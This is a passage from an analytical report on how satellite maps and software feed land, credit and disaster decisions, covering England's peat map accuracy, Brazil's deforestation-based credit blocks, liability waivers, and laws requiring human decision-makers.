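The Senate has moved faster on a proposal to make embargoes easier to lift. Its agriculture committee approved bill 6531/2025 in June, as Senado Notícias' *Aprovado projeto que facilita desembargo de áreas em recuperação ambiental* (2026) reported, and the full Senate passed it on 2 September. The bill would let owners of embargoed land sign an agreement to stop the offence, repair the damage and return to compliance, according to Senado Notícias' *Regularização ambiental* (2026). It now goes to the Chamber. The bill would address the long wait after an embargo, but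 it would not give anyone warning before one is imposed. An owner who did nothing wrong would also gain little from promising to repair damage.

A third proposal concerns the software itself. On 4 November 2026 the Senate's science committee approved a national policy on artificial intelligence, sensors and drones in environmental protection. It would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects, according to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). Ibama could say it already meets that requirement because an official signs every embargo, including those that cover hundreds of farms.

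## What do satellite maps miss when they are used to allocate land?

When governments use satellite maps to decide what land should be for, such as where to plant trees, restore a bog or protect wildlife, they need to know who uses the land, how, and by what right. Much of this is not visible in satellite images. Detecting deforestation, as Brazil's alerts do, is fairly simple because an image can show that a forest has gone.

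### Land cover, land use and rights

Land cover is what is on the surface, such as grass, water or bare rock. Land use is what people do there. Tenure is the arrangement under which someone holds the land. Other people, such as villagers who graze animals or gather firewood there, may have rights over the same land without holding it.

Software can classify land cover from satellite images and sometimes infer how the land is used. Straight rows of plants, for example, usually mean a crop. The inference fails when different uses share the same cover. Two hillsides of heather may look identical from above, although one belongs to a single grouse-shooting estate and twenty farmers share the grazing on the other. A plan to convert the second hillside would affect many more livelihoods.

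English burning rules treat such rights separately from the state of the ground. Under the government's guidance *How to apply for a licence to burn on peat*, anyone who wants a licence to burn vegetation on deep peat on common grazing land must have the agreement of the others with permission to burn there. The applicant can't identify these people from a satellite image.

Seasonal use is especially easy to miss. Herders may bring animals to a dry pasture for two months a year, and an image from any other month shows thin grass and no herders. A planner who labels that pasture wasteland or marginal land is judging its value by its appearance. The mistake can then go unnoticed, because nobody thinks to consult the herders once the land is officially recorded as unused.

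### How Natural England mapped peat

Land maps can rely heavily on inference, as the England Peat Map does. Peat, a soil made of partly decayed plants, builds up in wet ground and stores carbon. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, launched the map in May 2025 to help plan restoration and estimate emissions. The previous national map was out of date and coarse, and it did not show peat depth. Kratz, Webb and colleagues (2025) explain in *England Peat Map Project Final Report* that surveying the whole country on foot would have cost too much, and that there were too few surveyors to finish in three years.

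The team started with more than 170,000 ground observations from 29 partner organisations and added over 21,000 of its own. It then assembled 82 candidate predictors, including:

- Sentinel-2 optical images from spring, summer and autumn
- Sentinel-1 radar data
- elevation, wetness and roughness of the terrain
- geological maps
- a national land-use survey from 1933 to 1949

A machine-learning program called XGBoost combined many small decision trees to learn which predictor values went with peaty soil. It then estimated the probability of peaty soil in every 10-metre square in England. The most important predictors were elevation, the old land-use survey and the autumn images, so the map depends partly on fieldwork that predates satellite imagery.

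*England Peat Map User Guide* (Hunt, Webb and colleagues, 2025) defines peaty soil as at least 10 cm thick with at least 20% organic matter. This includes peaty soil buried under up to a metre of other soil, where no camera could detect it. Natural England marks a square as peaty if the estimated probability of peaty soil is at least 40%. A square at 41% is marked as peaty on the main map, even though it is more likely to be ordinary soil according to the model. A separate layer gives the probabilities, so a careful user can find the doubtful squares.

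A second model estimates depth. The team compared its estimates with nearby field measurements and used the differences to correct the squares in between.

Another layer of the map shows vegetation. In the launch article, *A new peat map for England*, Waters and Jones (2025) reported that plants and land uses associated with drier conditions cover around three-quarters of the country's peatland, while Sphagnum, a moss that forms peat, dominates just 1%. In testing, the model found 57% of the Sphagnum squares, and 77% of the squares it labelled Sphagnum were labelled correctly. If those rates held nationally, the true share would still be only about 1.35%.

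Mary Creagh, then a minister at the environment department (Defra), told Parliament in January 2026 that the map had not assessed whether peatland was degraded, according to Parallel Parliament's *Peatlands* (2026), so it does not show that three-quarters of the peat is damaged. Parallel Parliament also records her saying, in another answer that day, that the map does not classify peatland by land-management definitions. Heather on a bog is land cover, and it takes other evidence to establish that the bog is in poor condition and whether drainage, burning or grazing caused it.

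### What 95% accuracy means for one farm

Natural England says that its map of peaty soil is over 95% accurate. Kratz and colleagues give the details:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.4% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 96.4% |
| Specificity | 95.1% |
| F1 | 0.913 |

Specificity is the share of points without peaty soil that the model correctly left off the map. Their report describes it instead as the likelihood that a prediction of peaty soil is correct, but that is precision, which the table of results leaves out. Precision follows from the other figures:

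precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.913 × 0.964) / (1.928 − 0.913) ≈ 0.87

So about 13% of the test points that the model labelled peaty were not.

The share of mapped peaty soil that is really ordinary soil could be higher across England than in the test, because peaty soil makes up less of the country than of the survey data. About a quarter of the survey points were peaty, whereas the map shows 11,047 square kilometres of peaty soil, or about 8.5% of England. If the model wrongly labelled 4.9% of all ordinary soil as peaty, as it did in the test, roughly 6,000 of those square kilometres would be mistakes. The real total is probably much smaller, since a city street or a chalk down is easier to rule out than a wet hillside. Still, a hill farmer can't judge from the published accuracy how far to trust the map on one farm.

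The test may also have been too easy. The team allowed up to five observations in each 100-metre square and set aside a random quarter for testing, so a test point could lie in the same bog as points the model had learned from, a few metres away. Mapping a farm that nobody has surveyed is harder. The team also used spatial cross-validation, which can guard against this problem, but the published scores appear to come from the random quarter.

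Depth is less certain than extent. The typical error, measured as the root mean square error, is 30.9 cm:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted depth − measured depth)²)

The burning rules apply to peat deeper than 30 cm, so the typical error is as large as the legal threshold. Peat in a square with a predicted depth of 45 cm could easily be deeper or shallower than 30 cm.

The depth estimates had an error of 67.5 cm before correction with nearby measurements, so estimates far from any measurement deserve much less trust. Natural England publishes a confidence layer for depth, but averages it over squares 10 km across to hide the locations of private survey data. A farmer can't use it to tell whether anyone took a measurement nearby.

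Hunt and colleagues advise users to trust the map more for regions than for single sites, because most overestimates and underestimates cancel out over a large area. But consistent errors don't cancel out, such as when the model always misclassifies a type of rock as peat. Kratz and colleagues warn that predictions are weaker in the lowlands, where there are fewer survey points. Drained farmland there produces the vast majority of emissions from England's peat, according to Waters and Jones.

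### Granite, shadows and slurry

Readers complained about the map under the launch article soon after publication. Cat Frampton, a farmer on Dartmoor, wrote that it showed 87 cm of peat on top of Haytor, a large granite outcrop. Another farmer said that it showed peat on much of his improved grassland, although there was none. An agronomist in West Devon said that fields mapped as having more than a metre of peat were mineral soil. He suspected that the software had mistaken dark slurry for peat in one field, though nobody had tested this.

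Farmers Weekly's *Flawed peat map risks land use and funding mistakes* later reported that the map labelled rock, water and shadows as peat. Its main source was again Frampton, so the article adds little independent evidence of how common the errors are. Complaints may also make the errors seem more common than they are, because people whose land is mapped correctly have little reason to write in.

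Kratz and colleagues had already documented similar mistakes, however. Their bare-peat layer overestimates bare peat in shadow and among dark heather. The erosion and drainage layers sometimes show large rocks as dams and stone walls as drainage ditches. These layers are separate from the one that shows where peaty soil lies, so their errors don't explain the one at Haytor. The team used radar data to remove exposed bedrock from the peaty soil layer, but if Frampton's reading is right, they missed the rock at Haytor.

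Frampton told Farmers Weekly that the developers had not tested the model enough in places without peat. The survey data did contain about three times as many points without peat as with it, but much of the data came from uplands and from sites being considered for restoration. Points on granite or limestone may therefore have been rare.

Readers also complained that the map missed some peat. One wrote that it left out a lowland fen near Exeter that already appeared on another government map. An omission like this could leave a valuable site out of a restoration plan.

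Creagh told Parliament in July 2025 that independent government experts and outside academics had reviewed the methods, and that officials had started testing early versions a year before release (Parallel Parliament, *Peatlands*, 2025). Reviews like these can confirm that a method is sound on average without finding individual errors, such as a mislabelled hilltop.

Natural England apologised for the errors and replied that the map "is not a regulatory mechanism" and should not by itself justify action at a site. It invited farmers to send in new survey data, preferably in a draft technical format, and said it was still developing a process for updates. The farmer with the improved grassland had asked how to challenge the map. In practice, he could challenge it by surveying his own land, which is a heavy burden for someone who did not make the mistake. The section on safeguards also discusses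 farmers' rights to correct an output.

### Has the peat map decided anything?

The burning rules are the clearest test of Natural England's reply, because a wrong depth could turn lawful burning into an offence. Since 30 September 2025, land managers in England's less favoured areas, mostly uplands, have needed a licence to burn vegetation on peat deeper than 30 cm, except on small areas that are steep or rocky. In its guidance, *Heather and grass burning*, the government tells them to measure the peat at five points in every quarter of a hectare, and does not mention the peat map. A ten-hectare burn would take 200 measurements, which is tedious, but anyone with a measuring stick can show that a granite outcrop isn't peat.

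In 2021 the campaign group Wild Justice argued that the earlier rules on burning, which applied to peat deeper than 40 cm, were unenforceable because no map showed where peat was that deep. The High Court rejected its application, according to *High Court stands up to Wild Justice on burning* (2021) by GWCT, a game-conservation charity that sided against the claim. The Moorland Association and others separately challenged the 2025 rules, but the High Court refused permission in January 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *High Court refuses permission to challenge legislation on burning on peat* (2026). The Court of Appeal later did the same, according to the Moorland Association's *Court of Appeal Refuses Permission in Judicial Review*.

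The new map might have influenced the rules less directly. In March 2025, Defra's *Heather and Grass Burning in England* estimated that the changes would protect over 368,000 hectares of deep peat. In September, the *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) put the figure at over 676,000. Natural England released its map between the two dates, but the September document does not mention the map or explain the increase. It bases the choice of 30 cm on research into the depth of peat that can support blanket bog, a wet upland habitat.

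Officials have documented one national use of the map. Creagh said in January 2026 that work was under way to add its data to the Greenhouse Gas Inventory, the official count of emissions. The map suits this use fairly well because the inventory, like debris clearance in Jamaica, needs only totals.

Errors in peat maps could affect individual owners who want to plant trees. The Forestry Commission publishes a map of land where new woodland is least likely to cause harm. According to its guide, the map excludes all areas in Natural England's peat map. Deep peat counts as highly sensitive. The guide dates from April 2024, so it must refer to an earlier peat map, but Farmers Weekly reports that the Commission has since integrated the new one. If so, land wrongly mapped as peat could take a planting proposal out of the low-sensitivity category, although no published case shows an owner losing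 permission or money this way.

England's Land Use Framework, the government's guide to balancing farming, building and nature, also refers to the map. Natural England's *Healthy land, secure future* (2026) lists the map among the resources that support better decisions. Farmers Weekly says the framework gives no clear warning about the map's limits. That would be a weakness, because Kratz and colleagues say the map is unlikely to replace a field survey at a single site and suggest hiding it when a user zooms in too far. A planner who receives the data through another system may never read that advice.

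Other consequences are still hypothetical. Farmers Weekly says that owners might face penalties or waste time on restoration schemes if the map misclassifies their land, but gives no example. The National Farmers' Union says in *Accurate baseline data ‘essential’ for new peatland map* that farmers can't have confidence in future policies without reliable data. One current grant, described in *Apply for a lowland peat water implementation grant*, pays for water management on drained lowland peat, but only where the water table is lower than is best for reducing emissions. The peat map doesn't measure water tables, so it could not determine eligibility alone. A reader of the launch article used the map to object to a proposed wind farm near Calderdale. This shows how quickly a map can enter a planning dispute, but it doesn't show that any official relied on the map.

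### Satellite images and forest rights in India

India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets forest-dwelling families claim land they occupied before 13 December 2005. Officials rejected some claims because old satellite images showed no sign of farming on the plots. Courts and the rules under the Act have since made clear that images may supplement other evidence but not replace it. That evidence can include statements from village elders and physical remains such as wells and burial grounds.

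The restriction makes sense because an image can support a claim more reliably than it can refute one. If it shows a field in 2005, somebody was probably farming there. If it shows only trees, a family may still have had a small plot under the canopy or left the land fallow that year. In an image with 30-metre pixels, a plot of a fifth of a hectare covers little more than two pixels, and trees at the edges may blur both. Land where people have rights to graze animals or collect honey may have no clearing.

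Suppose 100 families make claims and 80 of them are genuine. Old images show a field for 60% of the genuine claims and 5% of the false ones.

| | Field visible | No field visible |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine claims | 48 | 32 |
| False claims | 1 | 19 |

A visible field in a satellite image is good grounds for approving a claim quickly, but the lack of one is a poor reason to refuse. An official who approved every claim with a visible field would make one mistake, while one who rejected all the others would turn away 51 families, 32 of them with a genuine right.

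### When software proposes the plan

In all these cases, a person or a written rule chooses what to do with the land. Some researchers have built software that proposes this choice. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the software makes a series of decisions in a simulation, receives a score for the result and adjusts its strategy over many attempts to score higher.

Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the method to neighbourhood planning. Their software places land uses and roads on a site and earns a higher score for plans with green space, easier traffic and good access to services. CAPTAIN (Silvestro and colleagues, 2022) chooses areas for conservation. It learns in simulated landscapes to protect as many species as possible within a budget.

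Both papers report early experiments, not plans that an authority had carried out. They show that software can search through far more arrangements than a planner could draw. But the software improves only what the designers put in the score, so a plan that destroys an unrecorded grazing right scores no worse for it.

For example, a district might have to convert one of three parcels to another use and want to lose as little present value as possible. The software selects the third parcel because it has the lowest recorded value. But the recorded values don't include herders' use of that parcel for part of the year, and counting it could change which parcel is selected.

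| Parcel | Recorded value | Unrecorded seasonal grazing | True loss if converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Third | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The district expects to lose 5 but loses 35, which is 10 more than it would have lost by choosing the second parcel. If it also bases compensation on the recorded value, it pays for a seventh of the loss, and the herders may get none of that money.

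The software worked correctly, and a sharper image of the third parcel might not have helped. The choice would still have been right if the gap in the records had been small, because the third parcel is the cheapest as long as its unrecorded use is worth less than 20.

With more parcels, choosing the land with the lowest recorded value can concentrate these mistakes in the parcels selected. Suppose a district must convert 10 parcels out of 100. Ninety are correctly recorded at 25 each, and the other 10 are grazing land with a recorded value of 5 and a true value of 35. The software picks those 10, for a true loss of 350, when converting any 10 of the others would have lost 250. Every parcel it selects has a wrong record, even though 90% of the records are correct. A random check would probably make the records look reliable, so inspectors should start with the parcels that the software selects.

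In the three-parcel case, suppose the planner thinks there is an even chance that herders use the third parcel. Its expected loss is 5 + 0.5 × 30, or 20, which is less than the second parcel's 25, so choosing it without a visit would be defensible. But a visit would reveal any grazing and let the planner switch to the second parcel, saving 10 half the time, or 5 on average. The visit is worth making if it costs less than that. If the chance of grazing is above two-thirds, the second parcel is the better choice even without a visit.

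This assumes that the record for the second parcel is complete. If people also gather firewood there worth another 15, its true loss is 40 and the third parcel is the best choice after all. The planner should also check the second parcel and ask local people about both parcels, because an inspector who visits outside the grazing season will see the same empty field as in the satellite image.

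## Who answers for a wrong satellite-based decision?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to the invented Brazilian farm, even though its owner had a permit to clear the eight hectares. The bank followed a list that the ministry built from a map, and the map is correct. The owner has lost money without breaking the law, and it is hard to say who should put that right.

An accountability gap is a harm that nobody has to explain, correct or compensate. Satellite-based decisions can produce one when many organisations share the work, when a rule is based on a map despite the map's disclaimer, or when the person flagged has to prove the mistake. Gaps also arise when nobody kept the records, and when an error leaves someone out and there is no decision to appeal.

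### What each organisation did not decide

| Actor | Example | What it can truthfully say it did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite operator | The EU's Copernicus programme | What the pixels show |
| Model developer | Microsoft's damage-mapping lab | Where anyone sends help |
| Mapping body | INPE | Whether a clearing was legal |
| Register keeper | The managers of the CAR | Where a landholder drew the boundary |
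| Deciding agency | Ibama | Which polygons the map contains |
| Bank or insurer | A bank that offers subsidised loans | Which clearings bar a farm from credit |

A decision can be wrong even if each of these organisations meets its own standard. Suppose a refusal depends on five steps, each correct 98% of the time, and a mistake in any of them makes the result wrong. If the mistakes are independent, all five steps are correct only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), so nearly one farmer in ten gets the wrong answer.

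Brazil's development bank, BNDES, screens rural loans using alerts from MapBiomas, a Brazilian land-mapping network. Between February 2023 and April 2026, it received 5,592 active alerts and refused more than R$1.1 billion in loans, according to TNOnline's *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras*. BNDES treats the alerts as signs of illegal deforestation. However, MapBiomas says that it detects the loss of native vegetation and does not judge whether the loss was legal, according to Agência Brasil's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026).

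More than 80 other institutions handle BNDES's rural loans, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *BNDES barra R$ 7,9 milhões em crédito rural por indícios de desmatamento*. The clerk who passes on a refusal can therefore refer the farmer to BNDES, BNDES can cite the MapBiomas alert, and MapBiomas can reply that it never called the clearing illegal.

BNDES should still answer for these refusals, because it chose to apply stricter rules than the central bank requires. The alert alone did not force it to refuse, since under the general rules an alert without an official embargo does not yet block a loan. Agência Brasil reports that lenders made 831,000 rural loans, worth R$92.4 billion, to properties with alerts of clearing or degradation between 2019 and 2025.

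### Disclaimers that the rule ignores

The Ministério do Meio Ambiente says in its note on the deforestation list that an overlap between a clearing and a property does not in itself create "any presumption of illegality". But the note also describes a data file with a "judgement" for each year's clearing and a results column that lists every "impediment". A bank employee who opens the file sees an impediment, which is enough to stop the loan under the postponed credit rule.

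According to an article in Legal 500, each flag needs individual technical and legal analysis. The ministry doesn't provide that analysis, and INPE can correct only the map.

Disclaimers about data cause less trouble when the rules are consistent with them. Natural England says its peat map alone should not justify action at a site, and the English burning guidance tells land managers to measure the peat themselves.

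Copernicus similarly limits its responsibility for flood forecasts. Under the Copernicus Emergency Management Service's *Terms and conditions*, the data are "for information purposes only" and are not a flood warning, which only national or regional institutions may issue. Users also give up, as far as the law allows, any claim for damages against the EU and its data providers, whether in contract or in tort (the law on harm outside a contract, such as injury through carelessness). The service's *CEMS Terms and Conditions* (2023) extend the "information only" clause to its other early warning systems. GDACS (2025), a disaster alert service of the UN and the European Commission, likewise leaves evacuation orders to national and local authorities.

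These clauses are reasonable because a local authority may know about a new flood wall that a continental model leaves out, and because two conflicting evacuation orders could lead to deaths. They also make clear who should decide. However, they offer little help if an aid fund ties its payments to such a forecast. The fund sets its trigger months in advance, so a forecast issued as "information" then determines whether the fund pays. If the forecast is wrong and a family gets nothing, the family will have to complain to the fund, because the forecaster has already disclaimed responsibility.

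The terms for satellite images go further. EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency, sets terms for data from the Sentinel missions it operates. Its *Copernicus Data Usage Terms and Condition* (2025) exclude liability for damage from use of the data by the user "or any third party", except for wilful misconduct. Contracts normally bind only the people who agree to them, so the terms may not stop a lawsuit by a farmer who never accepted them. But the farmer would still have to show that the operator owed a duty of care to a stranger, which would be difficult.

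### The space agencies' liability waiver

Under the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters, space agencies supply free satellite images after a disaster. An authorised user, typically a civil-protection agency, calls a 24-hour operator, who checks the caller's identity and the request form. An emergency on-call officer then processes the request, according to the *Charter Activation Process*.

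Article 5.4 of the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Charter On Cooperation To Achieve The Coordinated Use Of Space Facilities* (2000) contains a liability waiver. Rescue or civil-protection bodies that ask for help must confirm that nobody will take legal action against the members over injury, damage or financial loss "arising from the execution or non-execution" of the Charter's services. The waiver therefore covers images that never arrive as well as misleading ones.

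The Charter's members help voluntarily and without payment, so fear of lawsuits could make them withhold images that would save lives. Article 5.4 also requires the bodies that request help to report how they used the data and to assess each case. This creates some accountability, because those bodies have to explain what happened even if no one owes compensation. But the promise not to sue comes from the rescue agencies, and an agency normally can't give up the claims of the people it serves.

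People harmed by a wrong satellite-based decision would find little help in space law. Ito (2004), in *Legal Aspect of the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters*, explains that the 1972 Liability Convention is usually understood to cover physical damage from a space object, such as a satellite falling on a house. It would not cover a misread image that led officials to evacuate people in the wrong direction. The UN's principles on remote sensing do not help much either, because they only refer to a general rule that states are responsible for their space activities.

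Ito also asks whether the waiver has the same justification as Good Samaritan laws, which generally protect bystanders who help in an emergency without being obliged to. Under the American version of the doctrine, though, volunteers owe a duty of care once someone relies on their help. Ito cites *Ingham v. Eastern Airlines*, a case about a 1962 crash in New York in which an air traffic controller had failed to give the pilot accurate weather information. The court held the US government liable, even though nothing had required it to provide the service. Ito infers that space agencies may owe similar care to disaster victims who rely on them, and that providing help for free may not be enough to justify the waiver.

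The comparison with air traffic control is imperfect because a pilot in bad weather relies directly on the controller, whereas a flood victim usually relies on local officials and may never see a satellite map. One American case is also weak evidence of how a court in France or India would rule. Ito's more modest conclusion, that there was no clear liability regime for misread satellite data in 2004, is better supported.

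### Who has to prove the mistake?

An authority that accuses someone of an offence normally has to prove it. But after a satellite flag, the person can face the consequence first and then have to prove the flag wrong. After Brazil's credit checks began in April 2026, the farm confederation CNA asked the Supreme Court to suspend them, arguing that farmers could prove their compliance only after being penalised, according to Brasil 247's *Agronegócio recorre ao STF contra bloqueio de crédito rural para quem desmatar*. The environment ministry has answered that the Prodes data are public and that owners can request a review.

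There is a reasonable case for asking the owner to prove some things. A farmer who has a permit can produce it in minutes, while an official might have to search several databases. Waiting for the state to prove each case also lets public money reach offenders. Brasil 247 cites a federal audit that found R$29.7 billion in rural loans with strong signs of environmental problems between 2021 and 2024.

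The case is weaker when the proof is expensive or the state should already hold it. An owner who must prove that an old orchard was not native forest may need to hire an expert. The expert's report costs no less for a small loan, so it burdens small borrowers most. In the state of Pernambuco, alerts equalled 4.7% of loan requests to BNDES, but the blocked loans made up 2.6% of the money requested, according to Folha de Pernambuco. If each alert blocked one request, the blocked loans averaged about R$107,000, a little over half the average for all requests.

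BNDES accepts a clearing permit, a plan to restore the damaged land or a formal agreement to correct the violation, but a farmer whose neighbour did the clearing may have none of these.

### When nobody can reconstruct the decision

To contest a refusal, an owner needs to know which image, map and threshold produced it. According to the Ministério do Meio Ambiente, the list's data file records the year and area of each clearing, the tolerance applied and the date the property's register entry last changed. The published description includes no field for the date of the satellite image or the version of the list.

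With an update every 15 days, the property data could change six times between a refusal on 10 March and a complaint in mid-June. By then, the farm might have disappeared from the list or be listed with a different area. Unless somebody had saved the March version, the owner could not prove that the list was wrong on 10 March, nor could the bank prove that it had followed the list.

Damage maps can be even harder to reconstruct. In one of the HASTE methods, the model changes every time an analyst labels another building, so a map made at noon may differ from one made five minutes later. A coordinator who saves only the map image can't later find out why a clinic was missing from it.

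*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a pilot of an AI system that recommends what to do in a disaster. Municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, the pilot recorded the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation. Staff then rated their trust in the system at 4.4 out of 5. The rating is evidence that they liked having a record, but their question remains unanswered because a record can show which model made a mistake without showing who is responsible for it.

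Good records can make it possible to correct a wrong decision. Malawi eventually received its drought payment because investigators could compare the maize variety in the insurer's model with the one farmers had planted.

### People who never receive a decision

Someone left off a map may receive no letter, reason or deadline for an appeal, and may not know that a map was involved, whereas a farmer who loses a loan at least knows about it.

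The CURSE'26 drone exercise shows how this can happen without any error in the damage model. Manzini and colleagues explain that the software labelled only buildings and roads already on its base maps, to save computing time. A newer home would be missing from the spreadsheet of addresses that the system produces. In one image, a single outline stood for a large apartment complex, so all its residents shared one damage label. Manzini and colleagues call this a failure of the building data, not of the model. They are right, but the distinction would not help a tenant whose flat was damaged more than the shared label showed.

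Complaints come mostly from people whom the software has wrongly flagged, so an agency that adjusts its software only in response to complaints will tend to raise the threshold for a flag. It will then receive fewer complaints but overlook more people.

### Can an unchecked map be negligent misrepresentation?

Manzini and colleagues argue that using their damage classifier, CLARKE, without human oversight may be "a form of negligent misrepresentation". Broadly, negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss.

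The researchers reason that emergency managers expect the maps they receive to be accurate. The managers usually have no contact with the drone pilots or with the data manager who runs the software, so they can't tell when something has gone wrong. Developers who neither correct those expectations nor limit how people use the maps may be legally liable for any resulting harm. The researchers cite a textbook on AI law for this claim, not a court decision.

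Suppose a dispatcher uses CLARKE's road map, which marked many undamaged roads as damaged in the exercise. The dispatcher sends an ambulance on a long detour around an open road, and the patient dies. The patient's family could easily show that the map was wrong. They could probably also show carelessness, because the researchers had said the road classifier was not ready for use.

The rest of the claim would be harder. If police had reported by radio that the road was open, the dispatcher should not have trusted the map. The family would also have to prove that the patient would have survived the shorter journey. The dispatcher, not the patient, relied on the map, so an ordinary negligence claim might fit the facts better.

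A disclaimer would weaken the claim further, because it is less reasonable to rely on a map that carries a warning. Much would depend on whether the warning was specific and reached the dispatcher. A dispatcher who read "may contain errors" would not learn from it that the software mistakes shadows and dark tar for destroyed roads. CLARKE's results also go into a shared folder as maps, images and spreadsheets that potentially anyone in the incident command can open, and those files would not include a warning that appeared only on the developer's website.

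Immunity could be a bigger obstacle. Many countries limit lawsuits against public authorities, especially over policy choices such as how to divide scarce rescue teams, and national courts generally can't hear claims against the UN. Authorities often have less protection when they carry out a routine task carelessly, as in the *Ingham* case. But the rules vary widely, and CLARKE's developers might also have some immunity because they work mainly at a public university.

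The claim would therefore be strongest against a private company that sold unchecked maps and exaggerated their accuracy, and much weaker against a public body that gave its maps away with a clear, specific warning.

### The moral crumple zone

The threat of liability gives developers a reason to put a person between the software and the user. That person may catch mistakes, but may also be blamed for mistakes that nobody in that position could have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this role to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system.

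One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But the designers had left out the gauge, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news coverage focused on human error.

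The division of work in CURSE'26 could produce a similar result. Manzini and colleagues hold pilots and data managers responsible for ensuring that the maps show none of the known failures. Yet lighting is the only one of the three main causes of road errors that pilots can influence, by flying at midday or under cloud. They can't remove a tree that hides the road or correct a misplaced line on a public map.

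The data manager has more control and can move the lines by hand or withhold a bad map, but knows nothing about the flight and can't predict who will use the results or for what. In the exercise, one of the researchers did this job. A county employee who did it during a hurricane would have the same responsibility but would probably know less about the software.

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Mahanta and Johnson take a stricter view of the human role. They describe a system that summarises written reports for aid workers, and argue that responsibility for harm rests with human judgement as long as people make the final decision. They also warn that people who don't understand such a system can become "passive validators". Holding reviewers responsible is fair only when they could have found the error. In one case the system cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report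 about Cameroon. An analyst could discover that mistake by opening the source, but even a careful analyst couldn't see a cracked column under an intact roof in a satellite image.

Elish's idea does not apply to every reviewer. An official who has time to check permits but approves a whole list without opening any of the cases deserves some of the blame. If the official's superiors set a target that left no time for checking, they deserve most of the blame.

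### How far administrative law reaches

Even so, satellite-based decisions may not need a new theory of responsibility. In most legal systems, an agency that makes a decision needs legal authority, adequate evidence and a fair procedure. It can't excuse an unlawful decision by blaming its map supplier, just as it couldn't by blaming a junior clerk. The person affected can challenge the agency without first finding out whether the image, the boundary or the software was wrong.

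This answer works well for remote embargoes because Ibama issues them in its own name. Brazil's Supreme Court was able to require a hearing for each owner without deciding who was responsible for every polygon.

It is less convincing for the credit rule, because a bank refuses the credit and banks generally have wide freedom to choose their borrowers. The ministry can say it only published information, and the National Monetary Council can say it only wrote a general rule. CNA's lawsuit could overturn that rule but would not establish whether a particular farmer had a permit. A farmer might instead ask a court to treat the list entry as an official decision and remove it. The ministry's "judgement" column would support that argument, but its disclaimer would count against it.

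Even a successful challenge may not repair the loss. Courts often cancel a faulty decision and send it back to the agency without awarding compensation. A farmer who wins after the planting season has the right to a new decision, but it comes too late to plant that season's crop.

Administrative law offers the least help to people who were left off a map. Even a statutory right to human review usually applies only when there is a decision to review. Some legal systems let people challenge an authority's failure to act, but the claimant generally has to show that the authority had a duty to do something specific. For example, an agency with 1,000 tents for 5,000 homeless families can argue that it had no duty to give a tent to any particular family.

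## Which laws require a human decision-maker?

Administrative law can hold an agency accountable for a decision, but it seldom requires a person to make it. Laws on automated decisions come closer to requiring this, but most only let the person affected ask for a review afterwards or require someone to supervise the software. Of the six rules in this table, only Canada's reserves some final decisions for a person.

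| Rule | What a person must do | Which decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Usually, intervene if the individual asks | Decisions about individuals that software takes alone |
| Data-protection law, Article 20 (Brazil) | Nothing explicit, though the individual can request a review | Decisions about individuals that software takes alone |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Intervene if the individual asks | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
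| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Take the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Administrative decisions by federal departments |
| Budget-office memo, 2025 (US) | Oversee the system and handle appeals | Federal decisions based mainly on high-impact AI |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Monitor the system and be able to override it | Listed high-risk uses, from December 2027 |

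### Decisions that software takes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

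In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a bank that refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued, as other data suppliers might, that the bank had taken the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave the applicant without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

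The ruling matters for satellite data because a mapping body or ministry often has the role SCHUFA had, supplying a list or score that others use to make decisions. The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A bank that refuses every applicant on a list clearly draws strongly on it, but one that overrules the list in a third of cases might not.

Article 20 of Brazil's data-protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including credit decisions. The original 2018 text required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement, Congress tried to restore it in 2019, and the president vetoed the change. Article 20 now doesn't specify who must carry out the review, so on a literal reading, a bank could use a second program to review a credit application.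 The bank must also explain its criteria and procedures if asked, although it can withhold trade secrets.

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations have more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they must tell the people affected about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A signature alone should not count as meaningful involvement, but the Act leaves the details to later regulations and the courts.

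### Federal agencies in Canada and the United States

Canada's directive applies whether or not the software uses artificial intelligence. It covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of an official, including systems that follow fixed rules. Before using one, a department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels:

- At Level I, the effects are brief and reversible.
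- At Level II, they are likely to be reversible and short-term.
- At Level III, they are difficult to reverse and ongoing.
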